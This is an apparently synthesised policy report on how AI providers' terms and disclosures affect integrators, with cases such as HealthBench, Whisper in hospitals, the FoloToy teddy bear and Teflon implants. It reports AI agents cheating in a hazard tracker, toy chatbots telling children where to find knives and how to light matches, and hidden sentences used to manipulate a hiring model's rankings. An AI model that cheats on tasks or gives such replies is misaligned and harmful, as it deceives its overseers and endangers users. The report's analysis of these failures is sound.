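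Tang and colleagues interviewed people who had volunteered to discuss documentation and were probably more conscientious than most, so the study can't show how common each habit is. It covers neither the big AI companies' largest commercial models nor the views of people who read the documentation. The closest evidence on those views comes from the vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?*, who often couldn't get details of the models in their own products. A survey that asked integrators which documents they had requested, received and used would be more informative than either set of interviews.

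### What happened when OpenAI began to support health uses

If bans keep safety information away from integrators, more of it should appear when a provider starts to support a use it once discouraged. OpenAI's approach to health allows a rough test. The table also draws on OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes on how it tested new models.

| Date | OpenAI's rules on health | Health information that OpenAI published |
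|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No telling people whether they have a condition or how to treat it | GPT-4 system card mentions the ban on health advice but has no section on medical performance |
| January 2024 | Tailored medical advice allowed if a qualified professional reviews it and the user learns that AI was involved | None alongside the change |
| August 2024 | Unchanged | GPT-4o system card reports tests of medical knowledge |
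| May 2025 | Unchanged | HealthBench, a test built from realistic conversations |
| August 2025 | Unchanged | GPT-5 system card reports HealthBench results |
| October 2025 | Tailored medical advice requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | None alongside the change |
| January 2026 | Unchanged | Launch of ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT for Healthcare |

In 2023 OpenAI explained its ban by saying that it hadn't fine-tuned its models to provide medical information. This gave integrators a general warning, but the maker of a dosing app couldn't learn from it which errors to expect. The GPT-4o system card reported results on 22 medical tests, many of them exam questions. The model beat its predecessor on 21, but the app maker can't work out from good exam results how often the model confuses milligrams with micrograms.

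*HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) is much closer to what an integrator needs. It judges replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written with 262 physicians, such as whether the model told a patient with alarming symptoms to seek emergency care. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 per cent and the older GPT-4o 32 per cent. When the researchers took the worst of 16 replies to each conversation, o3's score fell by about a third. For a medical app, this worst-case score matters more than the average, because a patient may receive the worst reply.

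OpenAI released the conversations, the criteria and the grading code, so an app maker can run the test on its own product. The GPT-5 system card compared models on the hardest conversations, where o3 scored 31.6 per cent and GPT-5's reasoning model scored 46.2 per cent. It also covered failures such as false statements and mistakes in urgent situations.

OpenAI also worked closely with one integrator, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda used an OpenAI model to build a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 patient visits. Those with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Penda could hardly have run this study with OpenAI if its contract had forbidden the tool.

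Safety information grew as OpenAI moved towards health. HealthBench appeared 16 months after OpenAI first allowed tailored medical advice, subject to conditions, and eight months before the company launched its own health products. OpenAI's plans to sell to patients and hospitals may explain this timing better than its policy change does.

Models also improved greatly, so OpenAI had better results to publish, and economic theory predicts that companies disclose good news more readily than bad. Millions of people were asking ChatGPT about their health whatever the policy said, which made the subject hard to avoid. Competitors were working on medical products too.

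Some information appeared even while the ban was in force. In March 2023, Nori and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, in which GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, so it had access and motives that few integrators share.

Employment is a useful comparison because OpenAI also allows AI in hiring decisions if a person reviews them. In 2024 its researchers published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. They deliberately studied fairness to the chatbot's users, which they distinguished from fairness to people it assesses, such as job applicants. That was a reasonable choice for a company whose main product was a chatbot, but it left open whether a hiring firm's applicants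 would be assessed fairly. Apparently, a provider may permit a use without giving integrators information about it when the provider has no product of its own in that field.

Two fields at one company are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a ban affects which tests a provider runs more than who may read the results. The maker of a forbidden dosing app could download HealthBench as easily as a hospital could, but it couldn't read a test that OpenAI had no reason to create.

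### When a safety test breaks the rules

An integrator can run many tests cheaply through an ordinary account. Suppose the hiring firm submits 5,000 pairs of applications and pays €5 per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. At about 2,000 tokens per application, the test would cost about €100, plus a little for the replies. A test of this size may be enough to detect a failure that shows up in average scores, such as a penalty for older applicants.

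Rare failures are harder to catch. If a model confuses units in one of every 1,000 dosing answers, an app maker that checks 300 answers has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such error. It would have to check about 3,000 answers, each against a known correct dose, to cut that chance to 5 per cent. A provider that has heard about the error from other customers could tell the app maker to concentrate its checks on small doses of particular drugs.

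A contract can make even a simple test risky. Under OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing", an integrator can't be sure which tests need permission. In 2025 Anthropic forbade customers to bypass its safeguards to obtain harmful outputs without its authorisation. The hiring firm may want to check whether a hidden sentence in an application improves the applicant's ranking. This is a standard security test, but a provider's monitoring system might flag it as an attack.

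Realistic tests in medicine or mental health cause similar problems. To find out how its app responds to a suicidal patient, a firm has to send messages like those such a patient might write, perhaps thousands of times. An automated filter could flag the account before anyone learns that the messages are tests.

If a provider bans a use outright, testing a product for that use may also breach the ban. A firm that ranks invented applicants as a test could argue that it hasn't yet breached anything because it isn't assessing real people. But a cautious firm might still skip the test for fear of losing its account, as a careless firm would anyway. The ban could then discourage the testing needed to show whether the product is unfit for sale.

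### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Researchers outside the companies face the same problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also protect them from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers or review suspensions.

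The technical commitment would matter more to most integrators. A provider is unlikely to sue the hiring firm over a test, but a suspension could shut down the firm's whole product. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had good reason to worry about suspensions, since Midjourney, for example, had banned an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at AI companies that accept reports of security flaws and other kinds, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone the flaw affects. It borrows much of this from software security, where a researcher who finds a hole in a widely used component can alert all the companies that depend on it.

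The shared system would especially help integrators. If one hiring firm discovered that a model favoured applications near the top of a long list, other firms with similar products could learn of the flaw without identifying themselves to the provider. Other providers could check whether their models had the same flaw. But an open list of flaws would help applicants who want to cheat the ranking, so some reports would have to stay confidential until there was a fix.

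Providers have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. The 2025 index by Wan and colleagues includes seven indicators for monitoring a model after release, one of which is a published policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. The companies met 43 per cent of these indicators on average. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. OpenAI described in detail its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws, but Anthropic left out key terms of its own.

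These protections suit academics and security specialists better than the hiring firm, which wants to sell what it is testing. A provider could offer customers a narrower safe harbour. It might allow any test on invented people, up to a fixed number of requests, as long as the firm reported serious flaws and kept the product off the market in the meantime. Some firms would abuse this to develop a forbidden product. But they can already do that without telling the provider, and with a safe harbour the provider would at least hear about some of the failures.

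### What embedded assessors can see

A few outside organisations now have far more access than any safe harbour would give. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access much like that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

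A month later, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The hiring firm, by contrast, normally sees only the replies to its own requests. It also pays for access and is liable for the product, whereas an embedded assessor does not sell a hiring tool or have to certify one.

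There are good reasons for the difference. An AI company can vet six people and watch how they handle its secrets, but it can't do the same for thousands of customers, some of whom may be competitors. The assessors also study dangers that could affect everyone, such as models that deceive their developers or escape human control. An employer usually won't learn from their work whether a model treats older applicants fairly.

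Under these arrangements, outsiders can see a company's confidential material and publish their conclusions, so trade secrets can't be a complete reason for telling integrators nothing. An assessor with the right expertise could examine failures in hiring or medicine, then publish a summary without revealing the training data or any customer's name. This would be close to Schnurr's proposal to give the most sensitive information to a trusted third party. The summary would also reach firms that had broken the provider's terms, because they could read it without identifying themselves.

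### Failure rates that anyone can read

An integrator doesn't depend entirely on its provider for safety information, because independent testers publish failure rates for many models. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

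These differences are large enough to affect a firm's choice of model, but each guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, while another answers 60 per cent correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest. About 6 per cent of the first model's replies will be wrong, compared with about 4 per cent of the second's. That gap is much smaller than the guessing rates suggest, and the second model leaves far more questions unanswered.

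Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A firm whose hiring tool must read four hundred applications could take these results as a reason to check that the agent has read them all.

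Providers also publish their own test results in system cards, which customers in breach of the terms can read too. Together, these sources make a silent ban less harmful than it would be if only the provider tested the model. But they cover general abilities and dangers, and only partly address the failures that worry the hiring firm and the app maker.

| Failure in the product | Nearest public measurement | What it misses |
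|---|---|---|
| The tool invents a qualification | Artificial Analysis's guessing rates | Mistakes in summarising a document, as opposed to recalling a fact |
| A hidden sentence moves an applicant to the top | Tests of hidden instructions in system cards | Small changes in a score that nobody notices |
| The tool marks down career breaks | Tests of social stereotypes in system cards | Rankings of whole applications under the firm's own instructions |
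| The app confuses units in a dose | HealthBench | The error rate for particular drugs and doses |

An integrator can fill some of these gaps if it knows about them. A hiring firm that reads in a system card about hidden instructions can design its own test of whether such instructions cause small changes in a score. It is much less likely to discover a failure that no public test resembles, such as confusing two applicants with the same surname. The provider may already have complaints about that from other customers, but no outside tester can publish them.

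## Incidents in which a product went against the provider's terms or warnings

Some failures become public only after a product is on sale, when a reporter or consumer group examines it. Such an incident helps in judging restrictions only if it is known whose model the product used, who built the product, and which term or warning covered the use. These facts are well established for a hospital transcription tool and a talking teddy bear, but less certain for a toy robot. The outcomes partly favour restrictions and partly count against them. Because reporters and campaigners chose what to investigate, the cases can show how a restriction worked but not how often restrictions work.

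### Whisper in hospitals

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell it. OpenAI advised against using it in "high-risk domains", including "decision-making contexts, where flaws in accuracy can lead to pronounced flaws in outcomes". OpenAI also warns in the model card that transcripts may contain text that nobody spoke. The advice isn't part of the licence, so a company doesn't breach the licence by selling a Whisper-based product to hospitals.

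Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, went against OpenAI's warnings by using Whisper in a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool. Nabla estimated that it had covered 7 million visits. The company had trained the model further on medical language, and told the reporters that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem.

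Nabla therefore had much of what an integrator needs. It knew about the main failure, it could run as many tests as it liked, and OpenAI couldn't change or withdraw the copy it had downloaded. But a medical company can't learn from a general warning about invented text how often this happens during a consultation, or which patients it affects most.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke and her colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without language disorders, through Whisper. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). In 38 per cent of those cases the invention was harmful, for instance because it added violence or implied a false authority. Burke and Schellmann give the example of an invented medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics".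 *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke's team also found more inventions in recordings with long pauses. A patient who struggles to find words after a stroke may therefore get a worse transcript than one who speaks fluently.

A researcher and a developer told the Associated Press about much higher rates. The researcher found inventions in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected, and the developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Longer recordings may explain part of the difference. If each short clip has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an invention, a consultation of 60 clips has about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. Nabla's real rate could be much lower, because it had adapted the model, or higher if its consultations were noisy.

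Nabla relied on clinicians to catch these errors by editing and approving each note. It also counted their edits and comments, which it called "a precise measure of real-world performance", according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. That claim is too strong, because edits reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a doctor who couldn't remember whether a patient had mentioned a drug had no recording to check.

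Burke and Schellmann don't report that an invented passage injured a patient. Consultations are confidential, so such an injury would be hard to find. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network funded both their article and the academic study, so the two aren't entirely independent.

OpenAI replied that it appreciated the findings and used feedback to update its models. It had no account to close, and Hugging Face had recorded more than 4.2 million downloads of one recent version in a single month.

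A provider can discourage a use and still inform the people who pursue it. OpenAI did both publicly with Whisper, though it had no duty to Nabla to do either. But its advice didn't keep Whisper out of hospitals, and its disclosure didn't ensure that clinicians could check the transcripts. Nabla decided whether to keep the audio, so better information from OpenAI would have reduced the risk only if Nabla had acted on it.

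The fault has persisted. In a 2025 study, Whisper large-v3, one of the larger versions, produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, from September 2026, found the same behaviour and points out that developers have trained other models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. Those models may have the same fault, and an integrator that chooses one of them may never see OpenAI's warning.

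Outside researchers have made more progress on a remedy. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany invented text, and adjusted that activity while the model was running. On recordings without speech, this reduced the share with invented text from about 87 to 27 per cent for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The starting rate is much higher than the 40.3 per cent in the 2025 study, so the choice of recordings affects the result, and neither figure applies directly to a consultation.

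Aparin and colleagues could do this work because OpenAI had published the weights. If the model had been available only over the internet, they would have had to wait for the provider to fix it. The provider could then have updated every customer's product at once, but each company running its own copy of Whisper has to learn about the fix and install it.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a toy maker based in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that held spoken conversations with children. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), a record in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought and tested the bear and three other toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), published that November. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives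 and how to light matches. It also discussed sexual topics in detail in conversations that lasted up to an hour, AFP reported.

FoloToy hadn't broken OpenAI's rules simply by making a children's toy. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, but it doesn't apply that limit to products other companies build on its models. It told Fox Business that its policies prohibit any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", and that this applies to every developer (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). This left the toy maker to work out which replies would endanger children.

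OpenAI also left the remaining safety work to the toy makers. It had said that they were responsible for protecting minors from "age-inappropriate content". OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider early on how people could misuse a product, but that guidance is about users who exploit children sexually. Kumma's fault was instead that the model itself gave unsuitable replies to whoever was holding the bear.

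In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a published statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A toy maker that read this might have limited the length of chats or tested hour-long ones. It isn't publicly known whether FoloToy had read the statement or what OpenAI had told it directly.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy soon after PIRG published its findings, and spokesperson Gaby Raila confirmed the suspension to NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public. The case gives some support to restrictions, because the policy let OpenAI act quickly, and FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and began a safety review. But OpenAI had also said that it monitors developers, and PIRG found the problem first, by talking to one of the toys, a bear.

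Kumma then went back on sale with a different AI supplier. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI's suspension had removed its own model from the toy but had not kept the toy off the market, so whether children were any safer depended on the new model and on FoloToy's review.

By March 2026, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore writes that FoloToy may have been lying about the model, opened a new account under another name, or used a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. A parent couldn't tell which was true, and OpenAI declined to clarify.

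The bear, Kumma, has since improved. When PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A plastic bunny made by Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had announced "a rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests. The bunny also told researchers where to find bleach and knives.

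Daily Voice mentions no action by a model provider against Alilo, so being cut off may have given FoloToy a stronger reason than Alilo had to fix its toy. But FoloToy also attracted more publicity, halted its own sales and changed models, and any of these could explain the improvement. The comparison is still mildly encouraging about enforcement, because FoloToy, which lost its supplier, is the one that now passes the test.

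### How providers vet the makers of children's products

After the Kumma tests, PIRG examined how easily another toy maker could get access to the same models. For a report published in March 2026, it signed up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was intended for minors.

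NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on the platforms of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Anthropic's question didn't prevent the product, at least at this early stage, but the answer could still be useful later. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the report, told Landymore that an AI company should want at least a list of everyone planning a product for children. With such a list, OpenAI could have sent PIRG's findings to its other toy makers in November 2025.

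The exercise shows that access is easy to get, but not that a provider would overlook a toy with thousands of owners, because PIRG never sold its imitation bear. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs automated classifiers to help detect harm to minors, and these may work better on heavy traffic than on a brief experiment.

Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's and forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claim to use Gemini. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* names the BubblePal toy and Miko's robots among those using Google's model. This evidence rests partly on the toy makers' own claims, which FoloToy's case shows can be doubtful.

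Miko's robot has also failed a safety test. Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, tested Miko 3 and two other toys for *AI Toys* (2026), using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rated the risk of such toys "unacceptable". When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested a roof or a window and added a warning to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). It isn't clear that Gemini wrote this reply, since a toy can combine several models with the maker's own filters. If Gemini did, the toy maker was breaking Google's terms and had little reason to ask Google for help with the fault.

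Google's ban may deter some toy makers even though five toys breach it. According to a Gadget Review headline, more than 20 children's toys run on ChatGPT. If both counts are roughly right, OpenAI, which permits such toys, has at least four times as many as Google. Deterrence could explain that gap, but so could OpenAI's greater popularity. Toys that run on Gemini may also be undercounted, because their makers have a reason not to advertise the fact.

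| Question | Whisper and Nabla | OpenAI and FoloToy | Google and Miko |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the terms or model card say? | Advice against high-risk uses, under a licence that allows them | Toys for children allowed; endangering or sexualising minors forbidden | Products for minors forbidden |
| What had the provider published about the failure? | Transcripts may contain text nobody spoke | Safeguards may weaken in long conversations | Not established |
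| What did the integrator know? | That Whisper invents text | Not public | Not public |
| Who found the failure? | Academics, engineers and reporters | A consumer group | A children's media organisation |
| What did the provider do next? | Said it used feedback in updates | Suspended the developer | No reported action |

Outsiders exposed the failures in all three cases, and providers' terms can make that work harder. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the US Senate in 2025 that testing whether safeguards protect minors is "precisely what responsible oversight requires". In his written answers, Torney (2025) objects to Meta's ban on overriding safety filters and to a Character.AI term against misrepresenting one's affiliation, which he says prevents testers from posing as teenagers. Testers who buy a toy in a shop can largely avoid this problem, because they don't need an account with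 the model's provider. This may help explain why so much of the evidence concerns toys rather than products such as hiring tools, which testers can't buy for $99 and talk to.

Toy sellers also put restrictions in the small print. A coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for children as young as 3 but listed with age settings of 16 to 18, Daily Voice reports. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests show the toys are safe. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 such toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Retailers can see what a toy is and whom it is for, but a model provider may not know unless it asks.

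### What 9,001 recorded incidents can add

Measuring how often companies report their own failures takes more than a handful of cases. To study this in *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor) and grouped the records into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks.

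Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk and quoted the passage that supported each label. This let the researchers check whether a company had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before an incident, and whether it did so in its next filing. The larger model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

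For 1,901 incidents, the type of risk involved could be compared with the company's disclosures from both before and after the incident. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk at either time. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 per cent.

That figure measures what companies tell investors, which may differ from what they tell customers. A provider could email every integrator about a fault but leave it out of its filings because the cost was trivial for a company of its size. Integrators may therefore hear about more than 2 per cent of failures, but the finding shows that they can't rely on these filings to learn about them, even though companies can be liable for misleading statements in the filings.

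Companies had already disclosed the type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents with systems they provided to others, but in only 24 per cent of incidents with systems they only deployed. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products and miss risks specific to AI, including changes that providers make without telling them. This is consistent with information getting lost along the supply chain. But a few large companies dominate the data, and Tesla had long warned about accidents with its driver assistance, so the gap may partly reflect which companies are in each group.

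The comparison mostly leaves out providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so they aren't among the companies with filings, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The main analysis also counts only the provider and deployer of the finished system, not the "upstream provider" (the coding rules' term for the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred).

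The researchers added upstream providers as a check. This brought in 53 more incidents, of which 11 involved Alphabet and 10 Meta, for a total of 1,954. They couldn't test another 23 links to upstream providers because the necessary filings were missing or uncoded. The 53 incidents make up 2.7 per cent of the enlarged total. This figure leaves out private upstream providers such as OpenAI, and incidents that were already in the sample because another listed company was involved, so it isn't the share of incidents in which the coders could identify the upstream provider.

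The published dataset records whether each upstream provider is named, described or unknown, so another researcher could calculate that share. Under the coding rules, a company that built the failed component itself is also entered by name in the upstream field. Counting names alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how often the records identify whose model was inside another company's product.

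The dataset also records whether a harm arose from misuse, but this label could miss incidents in which a product went against an upstream provider's terms or warnings. Coders compare the use with the purpose intended by the finished system's provider. FoloToy sold Kumma under its own name, so under these rules FoloToy would count as the provider and OpenAI as the upstream provider. A child talking to the bear would be using it as FoloToy intended. A researcher who searched the dataset for misuse might therefore miss a toy that OpenAI had suspended for violating its policies.

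### Why prevented uses leave no incident

An incident database records harm, so it can't include a product that a company decided not to build. Among the records that came only from the OECD's monitor, Allmendinger and colleagues even removed news reports of hazards, in which an AI system could plausibly have caused harm but didn't.

An incident database makes prohibitions look worse than they are because it omits the incidents they prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 companies would each make a toy with a model if its provider allowed it, and that one toy in ten would cause a recorded incident. There would be four incidents, none in breach of the terms. If a ban stopped half the companies and the remaining toys were no more dangerous, there would be two incidents, both in breach. Someone who read only the database would see two failures of the ban, although it had halved the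 number of incidents. If the remaining toys were twice as dangerous because their makers had no safety information, there would be four incidents, the same number as without the ban.

The same gap hides the benefits of safety information. If a provider warns a toy maker that safeguards weaken in long chats, and the company limits each conversation to ten minutes, the failure never occurs. The database contains neither the warning nor the incident it prevented. Incident records therefore can't show whether providers protect more people by deterring products or by giving developers safety information.

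Incident databases also depend on press coverage, which favours failures that are easy to demonstrate, such as a toy bear explaining how to light matches. Other failures are harder to notice. If a hiring tool gives older applicants slightly lower scores, each of them sees only an ordinary rejection, and an invented sentence in a medical note may look like something the patient said. A small number of recorded incidents in hiring or medicine is therefore weak evidence that restrictions work there.

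Repeated product tests avoid part of this problem because they include products that pass, which lets testers calculate a failure rate. In PIRG's November 2026 tests, two of the seven toys gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. If testers also knew whose model each toy used, they could compare toys built with the provider's permission to toys built against its terms. Very little of that information is available. Cross said in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* that the public has "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys before release.

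## What happened with similar restrictions in medicine

Medicine has a longer record than AI of customers using products in ways the supplier had disowned. In the best-documented case, a small company used Teflon, the plastic that coats frying pans, in jaw implants, although Teflon's manufacturer had warned against medical use. Lawsuits made the manufacturer's internal memos public, so anyone can compare what it knew with what it told its customer. No comparable documents about OpenAI and FoloToy are public.

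### Teflon in jaw implants

In January 1966 Charles Homsy, an employee of the chemical company DuPont, proposed making artificial joints from Teflon. A manager refused, partly because he doubted the venture would be profitable but mainly because the legal department had given little encouragement about the liability. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals decision in *Jacobs v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company* (1995), Homsy then left and developed Proplast, a spongy Teflon-based implant material, at a hospital in Houston. He founded the company Vitek to sell it.

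DuPont didn't want to make implants but was willing to sell Teflon to someone who did. In March 1967 it told the hospital, in a letter copied to Homsy, that it didn't make Teflon for medical use and hadn't done the long-term studies such use would need. It also cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in weight-bearing joints. One was by John Charnley, a British surgeon who had given up on Teflon hip joints because particles that wore off them caused severe reactions and eroded bone. DuPont would supply the material only after the hospital signed a statement that it would rely on its own medical and legal judgement.

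According to the Eighth Circuit's *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), Homsy replied that DuPont's reading of the literature was "crucially incomplete" and explained how his own research dealt with each problem. In 1977 DuPont had him sign a second statement, which described Teflon as a product for "industrial purposes only" and required customers to accept full responsibility for medical uses.

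Vitek's jaw implant replaced the disc of cartilage in the joint between the jaw and the skull. Vitek covered the soft Proplast with a film of another type of Teflon to protect it from wear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the implant's sale in 1983. The film then wore through, and particles spread into the surrounding tissue. Doris Jacobs, who received her implants in 1985, developed growths that ate away at her jawbone and lost 80 per cent of the hearing in one ear.

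The table follows the Sixth Circuit's account of the facts.

| Date | What DuPont had learned | What it told Vitek or Homsy |
|---|---|---|
| By 1967 | Teflon had failed in human hips and in the hips of dogs | Cited published failures and required a signed disclaimer |
| 1972 | Proplast was gaining acceptance in many kinds of implant | No warning mentioned |
| 1977 | No new findings mentioned | Repeated that it made no medical grade and had done no medical studies |
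| 1984 | Surgeons at a conference reported that Proplast could fracture and deteriorate quickly, though one study found some improvement in 93 per cent of patients | No warning mentioned, but Homsy spoke at the conference |
| 1986 | An internal memo warned that a Vitek implant might be too soft and shed particles | No warning mentioned |
| 1989 | Teflon sheds debris as it wears | Published this finding |

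The patients cited the 1986 memo as evidence that DuPont knew the danger, while DuPont said the memo concerned a hip implant and had nothing to do with jaws.

Homsy signed DuPont's disclaimers and kept making implants, and DuPont supplied the Teflon for more than 20 years. More information from DuPont might not have saved Jacobs either, because Homsy knew the early studies and had an answer to each. Like Nabla with Whisper, Vitek had heard about the main failure and believed it had found a way to avoid it. The case is therefore evidence against relying on information alone, at least when the information goes only to a customer whose business depends on the product.

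DuPont's information had two gaps. Its early warnings were about plain Teflon in hips, and the patients argued that these were no longer enough once DuPont had heard about problems with the jaw implant itself. The patients and their surgeons also depended on Vitek to pass the warnings on. According to DuPont's lawyer, Vitek began to mention possible fragmentation in its package inserts in 1985, about two years after it started selling the implants. A surgeon who had read Charnley's findings in 1983 could have chosen another treatment, whatever Homsy thought of them.

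### How the courts treated DuPont's warnings

Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. The Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont in about 280 of these cases together, under the doctrine that protects suppliers of sound components. It held that DuPont wasn't liable even if the finished implant's danger was foreseeable. The court noted that each implant sold for at least $50 but contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon.

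One judge dissented. He accepted that a supplier needn't research every product its customers might make. But given the evidence that DuPont already knew about this use and its danger, he thought a jury should decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell Teflon for implants or at least given Vitek adequate warnings.

Both sides could use the 1967 letter. The dissenting judge treated the studies behind it as evidence of what DuPont knew. But the Fifth Circuit emphasised in *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co* (1994) that DuPont had warned Vitek about failed experiments. In another case, a trial judge in Tennessee found that DuPont did have a duty to warn patients and had fulfilled it by warning Homsy and Vitek. The Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment for DuPont.

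DuPont's wins should reassure a provider's lawyers a little. DuPont described a danger in writing and sold the material anyway, and one trial court ruled for it because of what it had written. But the Sixth Circuit gave suppliers little reason to keep their warnings up to date, because it held that Vitek was always better placed than DuPont to assess the implant, despite what DuPont learned in 1984.

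DuPont lost once at trial. According to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, an Oregon court awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt, because DuPont had failed to warn consumers. The Eighth Circuit later listed the Oregon appeals court's 1995 decision in her case among those in DuPont's favour.

### Why suppliers left the implant market

In November 1989, DuPont told Vitek that it would stop supplying Teflon because of the lawsuits over disintegrating implants. The FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991. DuPont later announced that it would end sales of raw materials to all makers of permanent implants, even those willing to sign the disclaimers.

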